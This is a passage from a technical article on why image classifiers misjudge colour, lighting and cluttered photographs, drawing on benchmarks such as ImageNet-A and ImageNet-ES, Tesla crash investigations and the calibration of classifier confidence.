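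Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), three networks lost an average of 4.8 points of accuracy on grey images, while people lost 1.9. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), 76 of 88 networks changed very little in accuracy when the images were turned grey, and very little again when the contrast of the grey images was reduced to 20%. The other 12, including the early AlexNet, got fewer than half of the low-contrast grey images right. The choice of labels probably explains part of the disagreement. The 2017 study used 16 broad categories, and telling a bear from a bicycle depends less on colour than telling apart the fruits, birds and dishes among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

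Face recognition hardly needs colour. According to *What's color got to do with it?* (2023), networks reached almost the same accuracy whether they trained on colour photographs or on grey versions. When the first layer had only one filter, training turned it into a brightness filter.

Missing colour also does less harm than wrong colour. The networks in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020) were most accurate on objects in their normal colours, less accurate on grey images and least accurate on wrongly coloured objects. A blue banana activates colour filters associated with other classes, while a grey one doesn't activate colour filters at all. Faded photographs fall between full colour and grey, so fading alone probably does no more harm than removing colour entirely.

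### Clutter dilutes the evidence for the object

Clutter leaves the object's own pixels as they were. If $m$ is 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere, the image is

$$I = m\,O + (1-m)\,B$$

where $O$ is the object and $B$ the background. The trouble arises near the end of the network. ResNet-50 and many other convolutional networks average each of their final maps over all positions before they compute the class scores. Both steps are weighted sums, so the score for a class is, apart from a constant, the average of the evidence for that class at each position:

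$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i$$

For an image of the usual size, ResNet-50's final maps have 7 by 7 positions, so $N$ is 49. Suppose a candle on a crowded restaurant table fills about 10% of the frame, or five positions. Each of the five contributes evidence of 6 for "candle", and each of the other 44 contributes 1.5 for "restaurant". The candle's score is 0.10 × 6, or 0.6, and the restaurant's is 0.90 × 1.5, or 1.35. The restaurant scores higher, although the evidence at each of its positions is only a quarter as strong. If these were the only two classes, the softmax would give "restaurant" a probability of 68%.

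With these numbers, the candle gets the higher score only if it fills more than 20% of the frame. If the photographer steps closer, so that the candle appears twice as wide and twice as tall, its share rises to 40% and it scores 2.4 against 0.9.

This model is simplified. Real evidence varies from place to place, and each position in a deep layer depends on a large part of the photograph, so clutter next to the candle can also change the evidence at the candle. A network can also be trained to give most backgrounds almost no weight. The result depends on the averaging too. A network that kept only the largest value for each class would choose the candle, by 6 to 1.5, but then a single misleading patch with a value of 7 could decide the label. Dilution fits the earlier result that detectors did better on ImageNet-A than the classifiers inside them, but tests that crop the picture or replace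 the background measure dilution more directly.

### Why normalisation does not undo the changes

Nearly all classifiers rescale their input. For networks trained on ImageNet, the standard procedure subtracts a fixed mean from every pixel and divides by a fixed standard deviation, so it does not remove a veil or a shadow. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) lists the usual values, including a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229 for the red channel.

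This rescaling turns the red values of the two patches in the glare example from 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.50 and −0.37, a difference of 0.87. Under a veil of 0.5 the patches are 1.0 and 0.9, which become 2.25 and 1.81. The veil still halves the difference, to 0.44, as it did before the rescaling, and both values are far above the average of those the network's filters were trained on. Because every photograph is rescaled with the same numbers, one that was unusually bright or flat remains so. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette, 2024) makes the same point about colour. Fixed normalisation can work well if the training and test images come from the same source, but often does not if they come from different cameras or laboratories.

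Statistics computed separately for each image would do more. If every pixel has the same factor $s$ and the same veil $F$, and nothing clips, then

$$\frac{(sI + F) - (s\bar{I} + F)}{s\,\sigma} = \frac{I - \bar{I}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{I}$ is the mean of the clean image and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Both changes cancel. But a shadow usually covers only part of a picture and glare is strongest near the light, so no single mean and standard deviation suit the whole image. Clipped edges stay lost in any case.

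Many networks also standardise the values between their layers, a step known as batch normalisation. When classifying new images, they normally do this with averages stored during training, so this step has the same weakness as the fixed rescaling of the input.

### Learning the same shape again

A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole picture, so what it learns about a wheel on the left also helps it recognise a wheel on the right. It has no built-in sharing of this kind across colours or levels of light. An edge filter with weights only on the red channel responds to a red digit on a black background but gives zero for a green one. To recognise the green digit, the network needs a filter that responds to green or to brightness, and later layers have to connect that filter to the same shape.

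Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette tested this with coloured versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A small ordinary network misclassified 1.5% of digits in the hues it had trained on and 57.4% in other hues, though the second figure varied widely. Networks with built-in sharing across hues stayed at about 2%. The digits were just as legible in the new hues, so nearly all of the ordinary network's extra error was avoidable.

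Lighting causes a similar problem through the constants that networks add to their filter outputs. Suppose the edge filter has a constant of −0.15 and the network then sets negative values to zero. The kerb in full light gives 0.4 − 0.15, or 0.25. In the shadow it gives 0.1 − 0.15, which becomes 0, so the next layer receives no signal from the kerb. If a network had no such constants and no fixed normalisation, halving the brightness of the whole image would halve all the class scores, which would lower the confidence but leave the label unchanged. The constants break this proportionality, although they usefully suppress weak responses that mostly come from noise.

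This suggests how the rarity of deep shadows could cause errors. Detecting the shaded kerb requires a more sensitive filter. When few training images contain deep shadows, such a filter lowers the average loss only slightly, and it would also let more noise through on all the other images.

### Tests with altered and real light

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known test of these effects. It applies 15 kinds of digital corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. A network's score for each corruption is its total error as a percentage of AlexNet's. ResNet-50 scored 57 for changed brightness and 71 for changed contrast.

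ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of the unaltered images correctly. *A simple way to make neural networks robust* reports that its accuracy, averaged over the five severity levels, is 68.0% with changed brightness and 39.1% with changed contrast. This order follows from the formulas, since extra brightness leaves edges intact until pixels clip, while lower contrast weakens every edge. The size of the gap means little, though, because the levels of the two corruptions are not equally severe. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply a version of the images with stronger or weaker colours, but it is an extra for developing models and doesn't count towards the benchmark's main score.

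These results come from older models. *SwordBench* (2026) tested 19 corruptions on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. Only two, both kinds of random noise, consistently lowered accuracy across several versions of the model; changes in brightness or contrast did not. The test covered only two concepts and left out the highest severity, so it is weak evidence that newer models have overcome the problem.

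A digital change to a finished photograph also bypasses the lens and the sensor. To build ImageNet-ES, *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and took about 202,000 photographs of them, switching the ceiling lamps on and off and varying the sensor's sensitivity, shutter speed and lens opening. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) added ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 photographs under six kinds of lighting. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the main difference is that ImageNet-ES Diverse uses printed pictures, which depend on the light in the room, while a screen gives off its own.

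The table compares the accuracy of ResNet-50 with that of DINOv2-g, a much larger transformer that learned from 142 million images:

| | ResNet-50 | DINOv2-g |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 86% | 95% |
| Screen, automatic exposure | 32% | 84% |
| Screen, average of manual settings | 50% | 80% |
| Print, automatic exposure | 18% | 63% |
| Print, average of manual settings | 12% | 35% |

Part of the error is irreducible, because some of the photographs are so dark or bright that they have lost the features anyone would need to classify them. On prints with automatic exposure, DINOv2-g is wrong 37% of the time, so the irreducible error there is at most 37%. ResNet-50 is wrong 82% of the time, so its excess error is at least 45 points. That is a large excess under a describable condition, as the definition of systematic error requires.

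The camera's settings mattered more than the lamps. With automatic exposure, switching the lamps changed the networks' accuracy by only 2 to 4 points. ResNet-50's accuracy on the screen pictures ranged from about 5% with the worst manual setting to 80% with the best. It was less accurate with automatic exposure than with the average manual setting, perhaps because the camera adjusted to the dark room and overexposed the screen. Some of the photographs from the best settings were so pale that people had trouble reading them, so a network can still do well on pictures that are hard for people to read.

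Changing the exposure can also recover much of the lost accuracy without retraining. Baek, Han and colleagues photographed each print with 27 settings and kept the picture on which the network was most confident. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 18% to 43%. The network already had filters that worked for many of these objects, but the photographs taken with automatic settings had not given them enough to respond to.

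Digital corruptions were a poor substitute for the effects of real light and cameras. When Baek, Park and colleagues added aggressive digital alterations to a ResNet-50's training, its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C but fell from 50.4% to 49.1% on ImageNet-ES. Neither dataset tests the effect of clutter, because both leave the arrangement of each scene unchanged.

Baek, Han and colleagues also tried replacing the networks' normalisation averages, stored during training, with new ones from the test photographs. They compared two versions on pictures taken with automatic exposure. For the small network ResNet-18, accuracy on the prints rose from 13.1% to 15.8% with one version and 20.0% with the other. On the screen pictures, it fell from 39.2% to 30.7% and 34.2% respectively. EfficientNet-B0, another small network, became less accurate on the prints with both versions. New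 averages can correct a shift shared by a whole batch of photographs, but they cannot restore clipped detail or supply filters that the network never learned.

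## Documented errors in photographs and on roads

The formulas for glare, shadow, faded colour and clutter predict how a network could fail, but few documented failures include a test of the cause. In one of the earliest careful analyses, from 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues compared a person with GoogLeNet, the winner of that year's ImageNet classification contest.

### GoogLeNet and a person on the same photographs

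One annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, with five guesses for each, as in the competition. The annotator's error was 5.1% and GoogLeNet's was 6.8%. The team then sorted the mistakes, 102 by GoogLeNet and about 77 by the annotator, according to what seemed to have caused them. Four of the groups show how differently the two failed:

| | Share of GoogLeNet's errors | Share of the annotator's errors |
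|---|---|---|
| Small or thin object | 21% | 0% |
| Photograph with a colour or contrast filter | 13% | 1% |
| Several objects from the list of classes | 24% | 16% |
| Closely related classes, such as dog breeds | 7% | 37% |

GoogLeNet and the annotator differed most clearly on small and thin objects. For example, GoogLeNet misclassified images of a standing person wearing sunglasses and a small ant on a flower stem. The annotator made no errors of this kind, so a better classifier could probably have avoided most of GoogLeNet's.

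The dilution formula predicts such errors, because GoogLeNet also averages its final maps before it computes the class scores. The network works on copies of the pictures measuring about 224 by 224 pixels, in which a thin object may be only a few pixels wide. Small objects may also have been scarce in training. As Hendrycks and colleagues note, ImageNet's test pictures tend to be simple, clear close-ups, and its training pictures came from the same sources. The 2014 comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

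The filters in the second row are the kind that people apply to their photographs to change the colours and contrast. The annotator got one filtered photograph wrong, and the team did not blame the filter for it. Russakovsky's team inferred that GoogLeNet copes badly with filters. The 13% is not enough to support this, because it says how many errors had filters, whereas the claim is about how many filtered photographs produced errors. The two are linked by a simple identity, in which $c$ is any property of an image:

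$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid c)}{P(\text{wrong})} = \frac{P(c \mid \text{wrong})}{P(c)}$$

The left side is the error ratio, which is the error rate on images with the property divided by the overall error rate. If 13% of all 1,500 photographs had filters, the ratio would be 13/13, or 1, and the error rate on photographs with filters would equal the overall rate.

The annotator's errors give a rough estimate of the missing number, the share of all the photographs that are filtered. If filters don't affect people's accuracy, that share should be close to the share among the annotator's errors. One of those 77 errors was on a filtered picture, or 1.3%, which would put GoogLeNet's error ratio at about 10. But this estimate rests on a single picture, and the true share could easily be as high as 7%, which would lower the ratio to about 2. The annotator's errors were also largely on pictures of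 similar-looking animals, which people may filter less often than other pictures.

GoogLeNet probably had more trouble with filtered photographs, though how much more is unknown. The analysis did not compare the same photographs with and without filters, so it cannot prove that the filters caused the errors. Proving that filters were rare would also require counting them in the training images, which the analysis did not do. It counted only right and wrong answers, so it does not show how confident GoogLeNet was.

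### How Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A

The 1,500 photographs yielded only about a hundred errors, too few to examine each condition separately. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues collected failures on purpose. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that any confusion among them would be a serious mistake. Confusing a Persian cat with a candle, for example, reveals much more about a classifier's faults than confusing two breeds of terrier. They left out classes that overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb", and classes that often appear as backdrops, such as "valley".

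The team then downloaded photographs that users had tagged with these classes on iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites. Two ResNet-50 networks, both trained on ImageNet, looked at ten crops of every picture. If either network classified any crop correctly, or gave the correct class a confidence above 15%, the team discarded the picture. Some confusions, such as Persian cat and lynx, were far more common than others, so a second step kept at most 15 pictures of each. Finally, graduate students picked out clear pictures that showed an object from only one of the classes. The numbers for dragonflies show how much each step removed:

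| Step | Pictures left |
|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| Discard what the networks recognise | 8,925 |
| Keep at most 15 of each confusion | 1,452 |
| Choose clear pictures by hand | 80 |

The second row is informative because it describes the collection before the team began to shape it by hand. Both networks failed on about 11% of the dragonfly pictures in all ten crops. Some of these pictures may show the insect too poorly for anyone to recognise, so some of the errors may be unavoidable. Even so, failures were fairly common among pictures that people took for their own purposes.

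The third row shows how varied the failures were. If no confusion appears more than 15 times, the 1,452 pictures must include at least 97 different confusions. A single misleading cue, such as a green background that always suggested the same animal, would have produced far fewer.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would correctly label about 90% of the 7,500 photographs in the finished set. A ResNet-50 that the team trained from scratch, and did not use to select the photographs, scored 2.17%, while random guessing among 200 classes would score 0.5%. If people can label 90% correctly, the irreducible error is at most about 10%, and ResNet-50's error exceeds it by at least 87 points.

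That excess is very large, but ImageNet-A as a whole does not count as one systematic error, because "photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong" describes the network's answers rather than what the pictures show. The collection may contain many systematic errors, each with its own visual description, but one has to look at the photographs to find them.

### Errors of colour, texture and background

After viewing tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues described several recurring kinds of error. In one, the network applies a class too widely. It may label metal objects "sundial" and thin lines that spread from a point "harvestman", a long-legged relative of spiders. It classifies tricycles as bicycles, and digital clocks as keyboards or calculators.

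Other errors seem to come from colour and texture. The team's best evidence is a picture that a network labelled "banana" with high confidence. When they changed only the colours, the network gave the right answer, which makes this one of the few errors with an established cause. However, it is a single picture, and the colour that misled the network was not faded. The case fits the earlier finding that wrong colours do more harm than missing ones.

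A network can also associate a background with a class, because the label doesn't specify which part of the picture it refers to. Networks have learned to treat wood as evidence of nails, snow of shovels, feeders of hummingbirds, leafy branches of white-headed capuchin monkeys, and large rubbish bins of garbage trucks.

These examples fit the version of the rarity explanation that concerns rare combinations. Feeders without hummingbirds may have been rare in the training data even if feeders were not. But the team did not count such images, so their rarity, the first premise of the explanation, remains an assumption here.

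The evidence that backgrounds caused the errors is also weaker than the evidence for the banana. It consists of the team's impressions and of heatmaps, which colour the parts of a photograph that contributed most to the chosen class. A heatmap can show that the snow contributed to the label "shovel", but finding out whether the network would have recognised the object on a different background requires cropping the picture or replacing the background, as later studies did.

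One example is hard to fit into any of these groups. In a series of pictures of a swimming alligator, the network's label jumped from one frame to the next between classes with little in common, including cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. The animal, the water and presumably the light changed little, so a description such as "alligator in water" does not predict which label the network will give. It may still predict that the label will be wrong, which is enough for a systematic error, but the team reports no error rate for such pictures.

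### What a collection of failures can prove

Selecting photographs because a network failed on them limits the conclusions they can support. The first limit follows from the identity for the error ratio. ImageNet-A contains only misclassified photographs, so it can give at most the share of failures that have a given property. Suppose that 30% of its photographs have cluttered backgrounds. Clutter has nothing to do with the failures if 30% of the discarded photographs were also cluttered, but it matters a good deal if only 10% were. Telling these cases apart requires a count among the discarded photographs.

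ImageNet-A is not a reliable guide even to how common each kind of failure is. Its limit of 15 pictures for each confusion reduces the share of the most common mistakes, and the students preferred clear photographs. Strong glare or deep shadow could therefore be rarer in the set than among the network's failures.

The selection also distorts comparisons between networks. Suppose networks A and B each make 1,000 errors on the same 10,000 photographs and share 500 of them. On a test set made of A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. On a test set made of B's errors, the scores are reversed, although the two networks are equally accurate. ImageNet-A is made of ResNet-50's errors, so a network that errs on different photographs has an advantage on it even if it is no more accurate overall.

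The published scores do not isolate the size of this advantage. Being different from ResNet-50 is clearly not enough for a high score. AlexNet, the much weaker design that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, has little in common with ResNet-50, yet it got only 1.77% of the photographs right. The advantage could be larger for a network that is both different and good.

Some conclusions hold despite the way the pictures were selected. The newly trained ResNet-50 recognised only one in 46 of the pictures that the first two networks had misclassified, so the errors must come from something the networks share, such as their training images, design or training procedure. The students' score of 90% also shows that the photographs usually contain enough evidence for the right label.

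### More data and other designs

Hendrycks and colleagues changed these shared factors one at a time. The table gives the main results, with accuracy on ImageNet-A:

| Network and training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard ImageNet training | 2.17% |
| with adversarial training | 1.68% |
| with textures from paintings | 2.30% |
| with AugMix, which blends altered copies of a picture | 3.8% |
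| with Cutout, which blanks out part of the picture | 4.4% |
| with Mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels | 6.6% |
| with CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another | 7.3% |
| first trained on Places365, a collection of scenes | 1.56% |
| first trained on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-50, with redesigned layers | 14.59% |
| Res2Net-152, deeper as well | 22.4% |
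| DeiT-small, a vision transformer | 19.0% |
| DeiT-base, a larger one | 28.2% |

Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, raised accuracy by about five points at most. Adding textures from paintings to the training images had greatly improved accuracy on digitally corrupted images but did almost nothing here. Similarly, in the later experiments on real light, the benefits of training on digital alterations did not carry over to photographs.

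In the most direct test of whether networks fail because they have seen too few such pictures, the team fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 6,000 photographs, and tested it on the other 20%. If rarity is the cause, training on some of the pictures should help with the rest. The network still got fewer than 2% right, and its top-5 accuracy stayed below 5%.

This result does not rule out the rarity explanation, because the 6,000 photographs do not share one condition. There are about 30 per class, against roughly 1,300 in the original training set, and they were deliberately selected to keep the confusions varied. Training on a picture of a dragonfly that the network mistook for a manhole cover may not help it recognize one that it mistook for a banana. A small, mixed collection of failures is a poor remedy, but the result does not show whether training on 6,000 photographs with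 glare would help with other photographs with glare.

ImageNet-21K has about 14 million pictures in 21,000 classes, roughly ten times as many pictures as the usual training set. A ResNet-50 trained first on ImageNet-21K and then on the usual set gained 9.24 points. The larger collection presumably contains more pictures with each unusual condition, though not necessarily a higher share of them, so the gain is some evidence that the number of examples matters. However, the extra classes could also have contributed to the gain by training the network to make finer distinctions.

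Changing the network's design helped more. Res2Net-50 and ResNet-50 were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so every condition was equally rare for both, but Res2Net-50 classified almost seven times as many test pictures correctly. Res2Net-152 and the larger transformer did better still. Some of this improvement may come from being unlike the network used to select the test pictures. The transformers were also trained with heavy augmentation, including Mixup, which raised a ResNet's accuracy by about four points. Even allowing generously for both effects, rarity in the training images does not determine the error by itself. A better network can apparently learn more from the same few examples, or do without them.

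Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better designs were promising and that more labelled data had limited value. The second conclusion now looks wrong. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest version of its model classifies more than 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, about as many as the graduate students did. Like CLIP, the model learned from captioned images, in this case billions of them.

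The model is also far larger than a ResNet-50 and was trained differently, so it is unclear from its score how much of the improvement came from data. Some of the photographs may also have been in its training data, since they came from public websites. The 2% figure describes networks from around 2019 that were trained only on ImageNet, so it should not be cited as the accuracy of current models on difficult photographs.

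### The Williston crash

Failures on roads have more serious consequences, but they are harder to trace to an image network. The best-known case occurred on 7 May 2016 near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 miles per hour and passed underneath, killing its driver. Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, was controlling the car's steering and speed.

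In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2016), Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. In a longer extract in Traffic Technology Today, Tesla attributed the car's passing under the trailer to "extremely rare circumstances", but did not say how rare such a scene was in the system's training data.

Tesla's account of the lighting is physically plausible. White paint and a bright sky can both come close to the maximum brightness a camera can record, which would weaken or erase the trailer's upper edge in the image.

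The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, could not check this. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), investigators recovered pictures from the car's camera, but none showed the crash. They established that the weather was clear and the sun was high in the sky behind the car. A witness who had been following the truck said glare was not a problem.

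These findings make glare in the camera's lens unlikely. They do not contradict Tesla, which described poor contrast and did not mention glare. The sun was behind the car and lit the side of the trailer facing the camera, which would have made white paint brighter. The contrast between the trailer and the sky may well have been low, but nobody has a picture that could be used to measure it.

However, the failure can probably be explained without poor contrast. The car's data contain no sign that the system detected the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object, and the NTSB concluded that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, gives the technical reasons in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). Automatic braking required the camera and the radar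 to agree. The radar looked for vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car. The camera's chip, Mobileye's EyeQ3, classified targets using a large set of rear-view pictures of vehicles.

NHTSA then tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. Both avoided a collision in most tests where they approached another vehicle from behind, but neither responded effectively when a realistic artificial vehicle crossed or turned across its path. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed automatic brakes for crossing traffic in vehicles up to the 2016 model year. Since the systems also failed with an ordinary crossing target, the Model S might well have hit a dark trailer under a grey sky.

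NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a later crash that supports the same conclusion. A Tesla Model 3 hit a trailer that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, at 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019. The sun had not yet risen, so a brightly lit sky can't have hidden that trailer.

NHTSA's report on Williston mentions the training data only in a footnote, which says that the side of a trailer would not be a "true" target in the EyeQ3 dataset. This resembles the rarity explanation, but the dataset lacked a viewpoint, whereas Tesla had blamed the lighting. Side views of trucks are also common on roads, so their absence from the dataset reflects the job for which the companies had built the system. The footnote adds that manufacturers design these systems to avoid braking for no reason. The trailer is therefore closer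 to the badger shown to a classifier that has no label for badgers than to an object with too few training examples. NHTSA did not test the footnote's claim about the dataset, and it did not report how many side views the dataset contained or whether more of them would have changed the result.

The official explanation of the crash mostly concerns factors other than the image network. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, together with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. Each driver could have seen the other's vehicle for up to 10.4 seconds. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. NHTSA closed its own investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect.

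### Tesla's driving system in glare, fog and dust

A more recent investigation, into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), directly concerns visual conditions. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates but still requires the driver's attention. In 2016, Tesla's Autopilot combined a camera with radar. Tesla began to move away from radar in 2021, and FSD perceives the road with cameras alone.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024 because of four crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each occurred after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area where sun glare, fog, airborne dust or a similar condition reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

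On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more thorough second stage. The agency had by then linked nine crashes to the problem, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that closed the first stage. The document that opened the second stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends the investigation to an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists six further incidents for analysis.

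The suspected defect is in the part of the system that should detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this part failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

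Missing the vehicle ahead and failing to detect the poor visibility are separate failures. The first resembles a classifier's wrong answer, and the second resembles confidence that stays high when accuracy falls. The second comparison is only an analogy, because the documents do not include FSD's confidence in any of its detections.

Nine crashes also can't be turned into an error rate, because drivers cover many miles in low sun and NHTSA does not know how many of those miles are driven with FSD engaged. In July 2026 it asked Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by visibility. NHTSA also believes crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes in a uniform way.

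Tesla has changed the system since the first crashes. It began developing an update to the warning function on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been using it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it. Tesla has also said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the harmful effects of glare on its cameras.

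If photon counting, a change in how the system reads its cameras, removed the errors under glare with no new training images, the problem would have been missing detail in the pictures, not a shortage of examples. In *NHTSA's Information Request ID EA26002-01 (2026)*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, the regulator asks for a technical description of the technique, all tests of it in poor visibility, and the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would come much closer to measuring the effect of visibility than a list of crashes does.

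The letter's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car can deal with by itself. Wipers can clear ordinary rain, headlights can deal with darkness, and a change of exposure may compensate for light that shines into the camera. The benefit of changing exposure is consistent with the photographs of ImageNet pictures under different camera settings, where a better exposure recovered much of the lost accuracy without retraining.

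In the fifteenth of the letter's 24 requests, NHTSA asks how large the training, validation and test sets were for two versions of Tesla's "vision failsafe", and how many examples in each set represented fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks when Tesla expanded these sets and how often the failsafe was right and wrong, and it requests ten randomly selected examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe. Checking the first premise of the rarity explanation requires such counts of examples, which researchers can seldom get for commercial systems.

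But the request concerns only the failsafe, which judges whether visibility is poor. The networks that detect vehicles and pedestrians may have learned from different data. A low count of glare pictures would show that the failsafe had few examples, but showing that more would have helped would still require a comparison with a retrained version. Neither the Williston inquiries nor the published documents of this investigation include such a test. Both cases concern complete driving systems, and neither establishes that rarity in the training data caused a crash.

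NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to reply. The investigation still appeared to be open when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it after another crash on 13 October. Shortly before midnight, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway, past cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or established that poor visibility contributed.

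## Why wrong answers can carry high confidence

NHTSA suspects a defect in the part of Tesla's system that should detect poor visibility. An ordinary image classifier has no such part. Its only measure of uncertainty is its confidence, which the softmax function computes from the class scores alone.

### What the softmax compares

Suppose three classes get scores of 2, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, so the first class receives 7.39 out of 9.39, or 79%. If all three scores triple, to 6, 0 and 0, the label stays the same but the confidence rises to 99.5%. If the original scores halve, it falls to 58%.

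This calculation does not compare the photograph with the training images. High confidence means only that the evidence the network extracted favours one class by a wide margin, and an unfamiliar picture can produce that margin too. Hendrycks and colleagues show a photograph of a dragonfly that a network labelled "banana", presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby.

Training also tends to widen the margins. When a network assigns a probability of 79% to the correct class of a training image, the loss is 0.24. Tripling the scores lowers the loss to 0.005, although the predicted class was already correct. A network that fits nearly all its training images can therefore keep lowering its loss by enlarging its weights, without classifying any more test images correctly. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the networks of that time were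 poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. They identified weight decay, a penalty on large weights, as one factor.

### Calibration error

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting a classifier's answers into $m$ buckets by confidence and comparing confidence with accuracy in each. The expected calibration error is the average gap:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\,\big|$$

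Here $n$ is the number of images, $|B_i|$ is the number in bucket $i$, and $\text{acc}$ and $\text{conf}$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bucket. An error of 0.10 means accuracy and confidence differ by 10 percentage points on average.

A rare subgroup has little weight in this average, and its gap can even disappear from it completely. Suppose that a classifier gives 1,000 answers, all at 90% confidence:

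| | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 875 | 92.1% | 90% |
| Glare | 50 | 25 | 50% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% |

The classifier is overconfident by 40 points under glare, but its overall calibration error is exactly zero because slight underconfidence on the ordinary images cancels this out.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current models tend to be underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of them correctly, with a calibration error of 0.094, while a vision transformer classified 81.8% correctly, with an error of 0.038. If ConvNeXt's calibration error comes entirely from underconfidence, its average confidence is about 77%. The model could still be overconfident on pictures with glare.

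Measuring the subgroup separately is also difficult because it contains few images. If 100 glare images are split into ten equal buckets, each bucket's accuracy is computed from only ten images. When about half the answers are right, chance alone moves that accuracy by an average of 12 points, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier would appear to have a calibration error of about 0.12. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) shows that this bias depends on the classifier's accuracy. In one of its comparisons, changing the number of buckets reversed the relation between accuracy and calibration error.

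Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence is informative. As Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a classifier would be perfectly calibrated if, for every image, it assigned each class a probability equal to that class's overall frequency, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to trust.

### The ReLU theorem

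Explanations of overconfidence often include a mathematical result from Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018). In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, they proved that for a large family of networks, scaling up nearly any input far enough produces almost full confidence in some class. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the step that sets negative values to zero.

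The proof starts from the fact that ReLU either passes a value on unchanged or replaces it with zero. As long as the same values stay positive throughout the network, each class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into regions, each with its own weights and constants. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region cannot re-enter it.

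Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. The scaled input moves outward along a straight line, and because it can enter each region only once, it must eventually stay in one of them. There, the gap between the scores of classes $k$ and $l$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_l(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l)$$

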